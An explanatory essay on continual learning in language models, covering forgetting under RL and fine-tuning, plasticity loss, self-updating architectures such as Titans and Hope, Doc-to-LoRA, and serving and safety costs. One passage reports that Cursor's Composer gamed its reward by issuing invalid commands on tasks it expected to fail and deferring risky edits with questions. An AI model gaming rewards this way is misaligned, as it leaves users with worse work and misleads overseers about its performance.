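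### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Models forget much less when they train on their own outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model trained on its own answers and was rewarded only for correct ones. A three-billion-parameter language model was trained on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on older, unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on those benchmarks.

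Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour no more than it has to. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities q and p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(answer) × ln( q(answer) / p(answer) )

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, "four" and "4". The model currently writes "four" 30% of the time, "4" 10% of the time and something wrong 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the model can reach perfect accuracy while keeping their ratio of three to one. It then writes "four" 75% of the time and "4" 25% of the time, a KL divergence of about 0.9 from the original model. Fine-tuning the original model on demonstrations that always use "4" would instead produce a divergence of about 2.3. Both resulting models are always right, but the one trained on demonstrations has moved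 about two and a half times as far with no gain in accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They also tested how well this closeness, measured by KL divergence on the new task, predicts forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. (The version that predicts best puts the original model's probabilities in place of q.)

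In that experiment, the researchers could calculate which training labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from finishing training close to the starting point, which other methods can also do. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and they can't explain why a bigger shift on one task damages performance on another.

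Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces some of the time, which protects old knowledge but limits what training can add. A model with no knowledge of Zorvathine would almost never guess that it melts when cooled, so there would be almost no correct answers to reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this by showing a demonstration to a teacher copy of the model, which then guides the student, the copy being trained, on its own answers. This method depends on how well the teacher learns from its context. It therefore does not solve Byrnes's textbook problem, because a model that cannot understand a new concept in its prompt cannot teach it to itself this way either.

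### Different kinds of change need different updates

A deployed model has to add facts without forgetting others, and it also has to cope with knowledge that goes out of date and learned patterns that slowly stop working. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods under four kinds of change, mostly on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3. Two methods rewrite the model's instructions, and four update all its weights by supervised fine-tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. The other two are Cartridges, which compresses text into stored activations, and In-place TTT, which changes some weights while the model reads, as the newer architectures Titans and Hope also do.

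| What changed | What helped | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects, one after another | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | An optimized prompt gained a lot on finance and lost nearly all of it after biology |
| Facts on Wikipedia, over three months | Reinforcement learning picked up some of the changes | Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation learned almost none |
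| Company reports, from 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation improved on future years | Reinforcement learning got worse, because its rewards were noisy |
| An email account that the agent itself altered | Written guidance and fine-tuning both raised success | Success was close to zero on chains of ten steps |

Rewriting the instructions can also cause forgetting, even with fixed weights. When the prompt optimizer edited its instructions to suit the current subject, it overwrote what had worked for the previous one. Compression avoided most of this forgetting but did not help the model learn much that was new.

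The Wikipedia result in the table comes from a cleaned-up version of the test. In the original version, self-distillation appeared to halve the model's score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15, but many of the supposed changes were only new formatting or reordered lists. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, self-distillation no longer lowered the score on unchanged facts, but it taught the model almost nothing about the facts that had changed. Reinforcement learning and a related method each scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes. The untrained model scored 0.17 on the questions used to test the related method.

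The company reports are weak evidence as well. The model had to predict whether a firm's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years. Near the end of the sequence, only one future year is left, with 50 test reports. A model guessing at random would score 62% or more on those reports about 6% of the time, so one such result among eight methods is not surprising.

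In the email test, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40%. But the model was trained on recordings of a stronger model's successes, which is closer to following an expert than to learning from its own experience. The written guidance, which came from earlier attempts, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on the same chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

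*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can use new information, not just repeat it. The questions concern news, changes to software libraries and the history of individual users. A system may have to replace an old belief, combine a new fact with what it already knew, or recognize that it does not know the answer. It may also have to use a fact that isn't in the question, such as when a user who became a vegetarian last month asks for a dinner recipe. Systems that retrieve notes and systems that retrain their weights both failed in systematic ways.

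### Losing the ability to learn

Even when forgetting old tasks doesn't matter, a network can become worse at learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of picture types, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so any decline had to come from the network. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

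The same thing happened with a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when nothing in its surroundings changed, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

In these networks, weights had grown large and many units had stopped responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit's gradient is zero and training cannot reactivate it. Other units become near copies of each other. The network started with a wide variety of random units, and training gradually reduced that variety.

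Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, is ordinary training with one addition. At each step the algorithm updates a score for how much every unit contributes:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit that outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 contributes 2 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.8 at that step, while a dead unit contributes nothing. Every so often, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb the network's answers, and protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

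With this addition, the networks kept learning for as long as the experiments ran. On a task in which they learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five at a time, ordinary training ended 5% below a network trained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed this gap. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is not inherent in neural networks. They also write that only methods that keep injecting variety preserve plasticity indefinitely, which is stronger than their own results support. Penalizing large weights alone kept the image-recognition networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks, though it worked less well for the ant.

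### A separate step size for every weight

Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast. He and Javed propose to cure it by combining continual backpropagation with a separate step size for each weight, which the network learns. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them, and only a few would change quickly.

Sutton published a method of this kind, called IDBD, in 1992. *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives its rules for a linear predictor. If δ is the prediction error and xᵢ is the input to weight i, then

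change in weight i = αᵢ × δ × xᵢ

change in ln αᵢ = θ × δ × xᵢ × hᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight's own step size, θ is a small constant and hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The step size grows when the latest correction points the same way as the recent ones, because the weight has been moving too slowly, and shrinks when corrections keep reversing. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) tested this on a toy problem in which some of the correct weights stayed the same and others kept flipping. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and kept large ones for the rest.

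The two-weight network shows why Sutton and Javed want both halves. A tiny step size for w₁ would protect example A, but the network could not then learn B, because w₂ gets no update whatever its step size. Suppose the algorithm adds a unit that outputs x₁ − x₂ when this is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs 1 for B and 0 for A. Training on B alone can now give the new unit an outgoing weight of −1, so the network's answer to B becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and its answer to A stays at 1. A random unit would seldom respond to B but not to A, and one that responded to both would disturb the old answer. The algorithm therefore has to try many units and keep the useful ones.

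None of these experiments shows that the cure works. Dohare and colleagues scored their image networks only on the current pair of classes, and in the 100-object test they kept training on the old objects to exclude forgetting. Their results show that continual backpropagation preserves a network's ability to learn, but not that it preserves what the network has learned. Sutton said that he and Javed hope to combine the two effectively over the next couple of years. Javed added that nobody could apply the method to an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else from the start.

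### Plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues (2024) thought a systematic study of plasticity in large language models was impossible because a single training run cost too much. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) have since run one on small language models, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* Their eight models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. Each model was trained on five billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, before the sequence was repeated with fresh samples.

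After every cycle, the researchers copied each model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, evidently because they had learned something useful from other languages. Eventually all eight models got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens, in a model with 83 million parameters.

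Larger models still decline, but later, and the delay grows more slowly than model size. If developers lengthened training in proportion to size, models would therefore eventually reach the point of decline. But the leading models have far more than 314 million parameters, and the experiment cannot show whether the trend continues at that scale. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline when they mixed the languages together throughout training, which suggests that abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. They measured growing weights and inactive units here too, but could not identify a single cause.

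Simple precautions help at this scale. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights more during pre-training, makes a language model gain more from later fine-tuning. This fits the result with penalties on large weights in image networks. Weight decay is evidently not a complete remedy, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a standard amount and still saw plasticity decline.

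Resetting a network to random weights restores its plasticity but discards what it has learned, and that knowledge can help a language model learn new text more than the restored plasticity does. In the language-model tests of *FIRE* (2026), a fully reset network could not outperform the old one on new text, even though the old one had lost some of its ability to learn. The paper's own method, which resets the network only partly, did better.

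### Learning from many users at once

Cursor already updates deployed models several times a day. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion provides feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

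0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor uses billions of tokens of customers' interactions for each update of its programming agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports small gains in one comparison. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

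Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed both behaviors and changed the reward. When a system learns from its use, mistakes in the reward directly affect its weights.

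Pooling feedback from many users makes learning easier partly because it averages out noise. Suppose the random variation in one piece of feedback is 20 times as large as the useful signal. Averaging n independent pieces divides the noise by √n. With 100 pieces from one person, the noise is twice as large as the signal, while with a million pieces from many people it is 2% of the signal.

A pooled batch also contains many kinds of work. If one customer spends a week on a single Python program, updates from that work alone would all push the weights in the same direction, as example B did in the two-weight network. In a batch from thousands of customers, other people's work substitutes for much of the old data and keeps the weights from moving too far in one direction. Cursor also uses reinforcement learning on the model's own recent output, the kind of training that Shenfeld and colleagues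 found causes the least forgetting. Cursor then tests each checkpoint before release and can reject one that has become worse at something.

Averaging across users removes noise, but it also removes what is particular to each user. If 70% of users want comments in their code and 30% do not, a pooled update makes the model write more comments for everyone. Javed criticizes the method for this. Jackson and colleagues are looking into versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would reduce the problem, but a model learning from one person would still have only a small, noisy and repetitive stream of data. Separate weights for each user would also add to the cost.

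### Whether forgetting is the main problem

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers have spent decades on the wrong problem, forgetting in small networks trained on many unrelated tasks. Larger networks forget less, partly because the gradients of different tasks are closer to orthogonal, so training on one task hardly affects another. Pre-training reduces forgetting further, and it helps more as models grow. Lampinen points out that developers train language models in successive stages of pre-training, midtraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that the finished models would not work if each stage erased what they had learned in the one before.

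This is a strong argument about how developers train models, but O'Neill and colleagues' result shows its limits. Their model was large by the standards of older research and had been through all the usual training, yet twenty short lessons lowered its general score by 19 points. The difference is probably that developers train on huge and varied collections of data, whereas the experiment trained the model on one fact at a time, as a system learning from a single user might have to. Forgetting seems manageable for a company that retrains on data from everyone, but still a serious obstacle for an assistant that learns from one person.

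Almost none of these experiments could have detected cumulative learning, which Lampinen considers the larger gap. The twenty invented facts were unrelated to each other, as were the three subjects in the comparison of eight methods. The best evidence is that the largest multilingual model learned Vietnamese faster after further rounds of other languages, an improvement of a little over 1.5%. The researchers had chosen Vietnamese because it had so little in common with the other languages.

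## Architectures that update themselves while running

Ordinary training does not prepare a language model's weights for further changes after release. O'Neill and colleagues tested a model that was damaged by adding just twenty invented facts to its weights. A model can instead be trained so that changing its weights during use helps. Several existing models work this way. They generate one token at a time, like other language models, but part of the network changes as they process text.

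### Learning to learn

This kind of training has two loops. In the inner loop, called test-time training, the model changes some of its weights as it reads a text. In the outer loop, the developer runs the inner loop on many texts, measures how well the model predicts each one while updating itself, and adjusts the starting weights to improve those predictions. The outer loop can also adjust the update rule, for example by changing the size of each step. The outer loop ends when the developer releases the model, but the inner loop continues during use.

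*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the outer loop matters by testing a deliberately weak network. The network has no attention, so it predicts each token from the previous one alone and can store anything earlier only by updating its weights. These updates barely improved its predictions when it started from ordinarily trained weights. When an outer loop chose the starting weights, the updates made it almost as good as a network with full attention.

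### How Titans stores and retrieves information

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a memory for everything earlier. The memory is a small neural network inside the larger one, and it stores information in its own weights.

1. **Form a key and a value.** Two learned matrices turn each token's internal representation into a key k and a value v. When the model reads "Biscuit" in "Maria's dog is called Biscuit", the key might represent Maria's dog and the value the name. (Real keys and values are lists of numbers and rarely have such tidy meanings.)
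2. **Measure the error.** The memory receives the key, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the value, ‖M(k) − v‖².
3. **Update the memory.** The model calculates the gradient of this loss and changes the memory's weights.
4. **Read the memory later.** A third matrix turns a later token into a query q, and the memory outputs M(q) without changing its weights.

The update in the third step follows two equations:

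Sₜ = β × Sₜ₋₁ − η × (gradient of the loss)

Mₜ = (1 − α) × Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the change to the weights and η is the step size. β, the momentum, sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α, the decay, sets how much of the old memory fades.

Suppose the memory is a single number that multiplies the key. It starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, the step size is 0.25, and there is no momentum or decay. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2, so the memory rises by 0.25 × 2 to 0.5. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −1 and the memory rises to 0.75. A query of 1 would now return 0.75, close to the stored value of 1.

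A step size of 0.5 would have reached the right answer at once, while a step size of 1 would have made the memory alternate between 2 and 0 forever. The outer loop is used to find good settings. In Titans, it learns rules that vary the step size, momentum and decay from token to token. Momentum helps when only the start of an important passage is unexpected, because it keeps the memory changing for the tokens that follow. Decay frees space in the memory for new material.

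Behrouz and his co-authors call the gradient "surprise". Sutton uses the word similarly, for an adjustment after a failed prediction, but the memory here predicts a value that the network computed from the same token, not what will happen next in the world.

The largest model tested had 760 million parameters. After training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, the version that places the memory's output in front of each new segment of text found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 97.4% of the time. Mamba2, which compresses what it has read into a simpler state, never found it. In tests of the memory without attention, removing decay lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum instead lowered it to 87.1%.

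*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that these results were difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open. The new paper therefore uses its own implementation. *Decision Titan* (2026) put a similar memory into an agent that learns from recorded behaviour, and found that the agent could remember what it needed through long waits in a maze. Without momentum, the agent's average peak performance was only slightly lower, but that average came from just two runs, one of them undertrained.

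### Blocks that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe an ordinary transformer as a system with two extreme speeds. Attention takes in every new token immediately, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change again. Their architecture, Hope, adds speeds in between. It replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks, and block i changes its weights only once every Cᵢ tokens:

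new weights = old weights − Σ η × (gradient for each of the last Cᵢ tokens)

Over a text of 16,384 tokens, three blocks that update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens will update 32, 8 and 2 times, respectively. The fastest block adapts to the current page and soon overwrites what it stored, but a slower block may still hold the same information. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a more flexible form of Titans, in which the parts that produce the keys, values and step sizes update themselves too.

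To test whether this reduces forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from material supplied during use, and then translate phrases into English. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one. For their continual learning tests, they converted Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters to the new design and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The baseline was Llama 3 with the same extra training but ordinary feedforward layers, so it had to rely on in-context learning.

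When the models learned each language separately, every version of Hope did about as well as the baseline or better. When they learned one language after the other, the baseline's scores fell almost to what it could do from pre-training alone. Hope scored higher with each extra level of memory, and with three extra levels it nearly matched the baseline's single-language scores.

This is good evidence that blocks that update at different speeds reduce interference between two bodies of new material, but weaker evidence that they are better than external memory. Software could store the material for each language and give the ordinary model only the relevant half, and the ordinary model did well when it had only one language to handle. The experiment also tests only whether a model keeps what it has learned, not whether learning the first language helps with the second.

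Behrouz and colleagues also trained versions of Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest averaged 58.0% on common-sense and language tests, against 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans. But Hope was much worse at exact recall. When it had to retrieve a particular item from a 16,000-token text containing many similar ones, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, against 61.4% for a transformer. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the loss comes from removing attention rather than from adding blocks that update themselves.

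### Continuing to train on the current text

Titans trains its memory on a separate task, matching keys to values. Tandon and colleagues use a simpler method for large models, training them on next-token prediction as they read. With this method, when a user tells a coding assistant that a function no longer exists, the loss on the user's words, which would otherwise go unused, updates the weights.

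The model reads 1,000 tokens, averages their gradients, takes one gradient step and moves on to the next 1,000. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain earlier information only in its weights. Only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network are updated. Each updated block also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

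The model had three billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. It predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, even at 128,000 tokens, and read a text of that length 2.7 times as fast. It was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before it had made any update, so part of its advantage does not come from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialize in the text immediately ahead, since later updates will prepare it for the rest. But a model with the same 8,000-token window and no updates fell behind full attention as texts got longer, so the updates evidently carry useful information forward.

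The weight updates do not carry exact details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention found it 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6% of the time. The self-updating model's 8,000-token window covers about 6% of such a text. At 64,000 tokens, the window covers about 13%, and the model's score was also 13%. It apparently found the passkey only when it was still in the window, so the weight updates contributed almost nothing. The researchers accept this loss as a consequence of compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant.

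### Writing an update directly from a document

A model's weights can also be changed without gradient steps. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, to read a document and produce a weight update in one go. The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters, and in the main experiments it produces updates for a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

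The update takes the form of a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that leaves the original weights untouched. If W is a table of weights, the adapted model uses

W + c × B × A

where A and B are much thinner tables and c is a scaling factor. For a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full update would need a million numbers. With a rank of eight, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they need only 16,000.

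The researchers trained the hypernetwork by distillation, using Gemma given the document as the teacher and Gemma with only the adapter as the student. After training on millions of passages, the hypernetwork could generate an adapter for a new document in well under a second.

The table compares it with ordinary distillation, which trains a new adapter for every document. Each score is a percentage of the model's score when it had the document, truncated where necessary, in its context window.

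| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on 25 generated questions | Distillation on the test question itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48% | 53% | 104% |
| QASPER | 53% | 48% | 95% |
| Typical time per document | 0.2 seconds | 7 to 8 minutes | 40 seconds |

The last column shows that a small adapter can hold the answer to one known question. It is harder to choose what to store before anyone has asked, and summarising a long conversation poses the same problem. On two of the three tests, the model performed about half as well with Doc-to-LoRA as it did when it could read the document.

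Adapters can also damage what the model already knows. Charakorn and colleagues used a hypernetwork to make an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model factual questions without the passages that contained the answers. With the adapter, the model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document because it was trained only on such questions, and they suggest adding unrelated questions to its training.

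In a more surprising test, the hypernetwork made adapters for the text-only Gemma from the internal activations of a second model as it processed pictures. Gemma then named the subject of the picture correctly 75% of the time, choosing from ten options such as a church or a golf ball, although the hypernetwork had never trained on images. But the second model could already recognise these subjects, so the adapter passed on an existing distinction rather than teaching a new one.

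Later work has applied the idea to far larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Given the adapter but not the document, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The model saw the correct preceding tokens for each prediction, which makes this much easier than reciting the document. If errors were independent, it would reproduce only about 4% of 20-token sentences word for word. Further training on real tasks and a measurement of how much the adapters help are planned next.

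### What remains after the session

A model can update its weights while running and still lose what it learned. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, prefers the term "test time memorization" because typically nothing the model learned carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. *Nested Learning* goes further and classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning that uses weights.

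| System | What changes during use | What remains afterwards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | A small memory network | Nothing, once software clears the memory | Extra computation for every update, and slower training with a deeper memory |
| Hope | Blocks throughout the network, at different rates | Whatever the operator saves from the slower blocks | Regular updates to large blocks, and a separate copy of them for each user |
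| End-to-end test-time training | Some feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network | Nothing, if the model returns to its starting weights for each text | Training that takes 3.4 times as long as a transformer's on texts of 8,000 tokens |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A separate adapter | The adapter, as a small file | Training a hypernetwork, then several gigabytes of working memory for each long document |

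An operator could save the changed weights of Titans and load them the next day. But the outer loop trained the memory to help within a single text, so it may not help with the next one. The memory also decays. A memory that loses 0.1% of its contents with each token keeps 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost nothing after 10,000, unless something refreshes it.

Lasting updates can still be worthwhile when the tasks are closely related. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot that trained itself on video of its own workstation. The robot improved much more when the researchers let its updates accumulate than when they reset it after every prediction.

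Adapters are the easiest kind of update to keep, and an operator can remove a harmful one. But a collection of adapters is much like a folder of notes. For example, Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks, writes an adapter for each, and joins the results, so the combined adapter grows with the document. The hypernetwork reads each chunk separately, so it cannot use what it read in chapter one to understand chapter two.

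### Whether the training data teach a model to learn

A self-updating model stores what its outer loop rewarded it for storing. Tandon and colleagues' outer loop rewarded better prediction of web pages and books, and their model failed to retain a passkey unrelated to the rest of the text. Charakorn and colleagues trained one version of their hypernetwork only on passages that contained a "magic number". That version preserved such numbers almost perfectly in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although it had trained on at most 256 tokens at a time.

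Some critics therefore think that data are the main obstacle to continual learning. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing at a task, receiving feedback and doing better on the next attempt. A textbook on banking may state that staff should offer a fee waiver before closing an account, but it will not include the 50 conversations in which a new employee closed accounts too quickly, was corrected, and gradually learned when the rule applies. If the outer loop is never trained on such sequences, nothing pushes it to produce an inner loop that learns from corrections. Titans might already be capable of learning this way, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on such data.

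The obvious remedy is to collect records of learning. Laskin and colleagues did this for simple games, but comparable records of people learning a profession would be expensive to gather. Companies whose AI agents receive corrections from customers are better placed than most to collect them.

A developer could instead rely on the update rule. Gradient descent can fit almost any data, so a model that keeps training on its own experience might not need examples of learning. Tandon and colleagues' model comes closest to this, but their weak network without attention gained very little from such updates until an outer loop had prepared it. Next-token prediction also trains a model on a mistake in the same way as on its correction. Their model trains on the text it writes as well as the text it reads, so if it wrongly closes an account, the update makes it more likely to do so again. It needs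 some way to learn more from the supervisor's objection than from its own error.

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for doing better on later attempts. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a version of this method. For each hard problem, it generated easier variants, practised on them with reinforcement learning, and then returned to the original. Proofs suit this method because a computer can check every attempt within seconds, whereas a bank might need months to find out whether a model is handling customers better.

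*vSFT* (2026) uses feedback more directly. A supervisor comments on an agent's work, a hypernetwork turns the comments into a change in the agent's weights, and the cycle repeats. This resembles teaching an employee much more than reading books does. But the hypernetwork still has to learn from earlier examples how a comment should change behaviour, so the shortage of suitable data shifts to training the hypernetwork.

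### Byrnes's reply

These systems generate text token by token while updating their weights, so sceptics cannot treat a limit that comes from freezing weights as a limit on all autoregressive models. Sutton's objection that a language model's weights never change does not apply to these systems either. But if software clears a Titans memory at the end of a conversation, the system retains no more than a model with an ordinary context window, and a frozen model with good notes may retain more. Whether weights change is therefore a poor test of whether a system learns continually.

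When a reader suggested that Doc-to-LoRA weakened his argument, Byrnes replied that such ideas were interesting but were not what he means by real continual learning, for which his standard is still a system like AlphaZero. The reader answered that if weight updates could give a model real understanding, a developer could freeze the updated model and it would understand just as well. The dispute would then be about whether language models can understand at all. But a frozen copy of an expert is evidence only that the expertise exists, while Byrnes is asking what process could produce it and whether that process can continue.

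The design of Doc-to-LoRA gives his reply some support. The hypernetwork works from the activations the frozen model produces as it reads the document, not from the document itself. If that model cannot understand eigenvectors because it has not learned about matrices, its activations will represent the chapter on eigenvectors poorly. The adapter can contain only what the hypernetwork recovers from those activations, and distillation has the same weakness.

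Titans, Hope and end-to-end test-time training avoid this problem, because an early update can change how the model reads later pages. A model could in principle learn what a matrix is from chapter one and use its new weights to understand chapter two. But it would make few updates. At one update per 1,000 tokens, Tandon and colleagues' model would make 200 while reading a 200,000-token textbook, compared with the million in Byrnes's Breakout example. However, well-prepared initial weights may make each update far more useful than a step of ordinary training, and the model could read the book many times. Byrnes's proposed linear algebra experiment would test these architectures better than the recall and translation tests used so far.

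## Whether freezing is a limit of the method or a choice by its builders

Cursor changes its models' weights several times a day, so language models don't have to be frozen. Most developers freeze them anyway, partly because of cost and safety concerns that would apply to any system that learns, including the ones sceptics want to build. Another reason is that nobody has a dependable way to update a model from one person's experience. People disagree about how to solve that problem and whether the solution would be a new paradigm.

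### Why one shared model is cheaper

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. When it serves a single user, this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a server needs ten milliseconds to read all the weights. If it serves one user at a time, it produces at most 100 tokens a second. If 100 users share the same weights, the server can batch their requests, reading each weight once and using it 100 times, and produce close to 10,000 tokens a second. If every user has different weights, this saving disappears.

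The other requirement is storage. A model with 1,000 tables of weights, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, has 100 billion weights, which take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. A LoRA adapter of rank eight adds 160,000 numbers per table, or 320 megabytes in all.

| Number of users | A full copy of the weights for each | One shared copy and an adapter for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
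| 1 million | 200,000 terabytes | 320 terabytes |

Adapters also keep most of the benefit of batching, because the server still reads the large shared tables once for everyone. A full personal copy of a large model is therefore too expensive for most people, but a personal adapter is not.

Long contexts also need memory for each user. While running, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read. If a model has 80 layers and each layer stores 2,048 of these numbers for each token, at two bytes each, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes, as much as 100 of the adapters above. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that finding room for this data is one of the engineering problems with longer contexts.

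Engram, a start-up that trains adapters for teams, bases its commercial case on this comparison. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a 2026 podcast episode, Engram's co-founder Dan Biderman says a model trained on a team's documents can use 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best frontier models 100,000. Notion, a workplace software company testing Engram's models, reports a smaller saving. Its co-founder Simon Last said the models used about a tenth as many tokens and approached frontier quality, according to Engram's launch announcement on Venture Capital Access Online. Both companies have an interest in the product's success.

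An adapter saves compute overall only if people use it enough. Suppose one saves 90,000 tokens of processing per question, and training it takes as much compute as processing 900 million tokens. The savings match the training compute after 10,000 questions. A team that asks 500 questions a day reaches that point in 20 days, but a person who asks 20 a day needs 500 days.

By then the base model may no longer be available. OpenAI will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, after 504 days, and it shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base models. An adapter works only with its own base model, so the customer would have to train another. Written notes are easier to move between models, as Tablan and colleagues found when they gave one company's model notes written by another company's model.

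A developer can also teach a skill once, before release, and spread the cost across all its customers. Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how many skills in most jobs are specific to one company.

Sutton and Javed hope that cheaper hardware will change these calculations. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, they said their goal is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts and could be dedicated to a single robot or person. Javed said this is impossible with current memory technology but thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

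### Why a changing model is harder to trust

A developer tests a model before release, and the results apply to the weights it tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" if a model keeps learning, Transformer reported. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, says that many methods for aligning models also assume a single, unchanging base model.

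Cursor can test each shared checkpoint because it has only one at a time. Suppose a company has a million personal models and a set of tests that takes one server an hour to run on each model. Testing every model once a day would take about 42,000 servers running continuously. The company would have to test a sample, or only the models that had changed most, and could miss a faulty one.

Amodei sees an advantage in fixed weights for this reason. In another interview in February 2026, he said that today's agents face a huge number of situations, but at least the same agent faces all of them. He expects continual learning to create new alignment problems, and suggested that one way to make AI safe might be not to let it learn continually.

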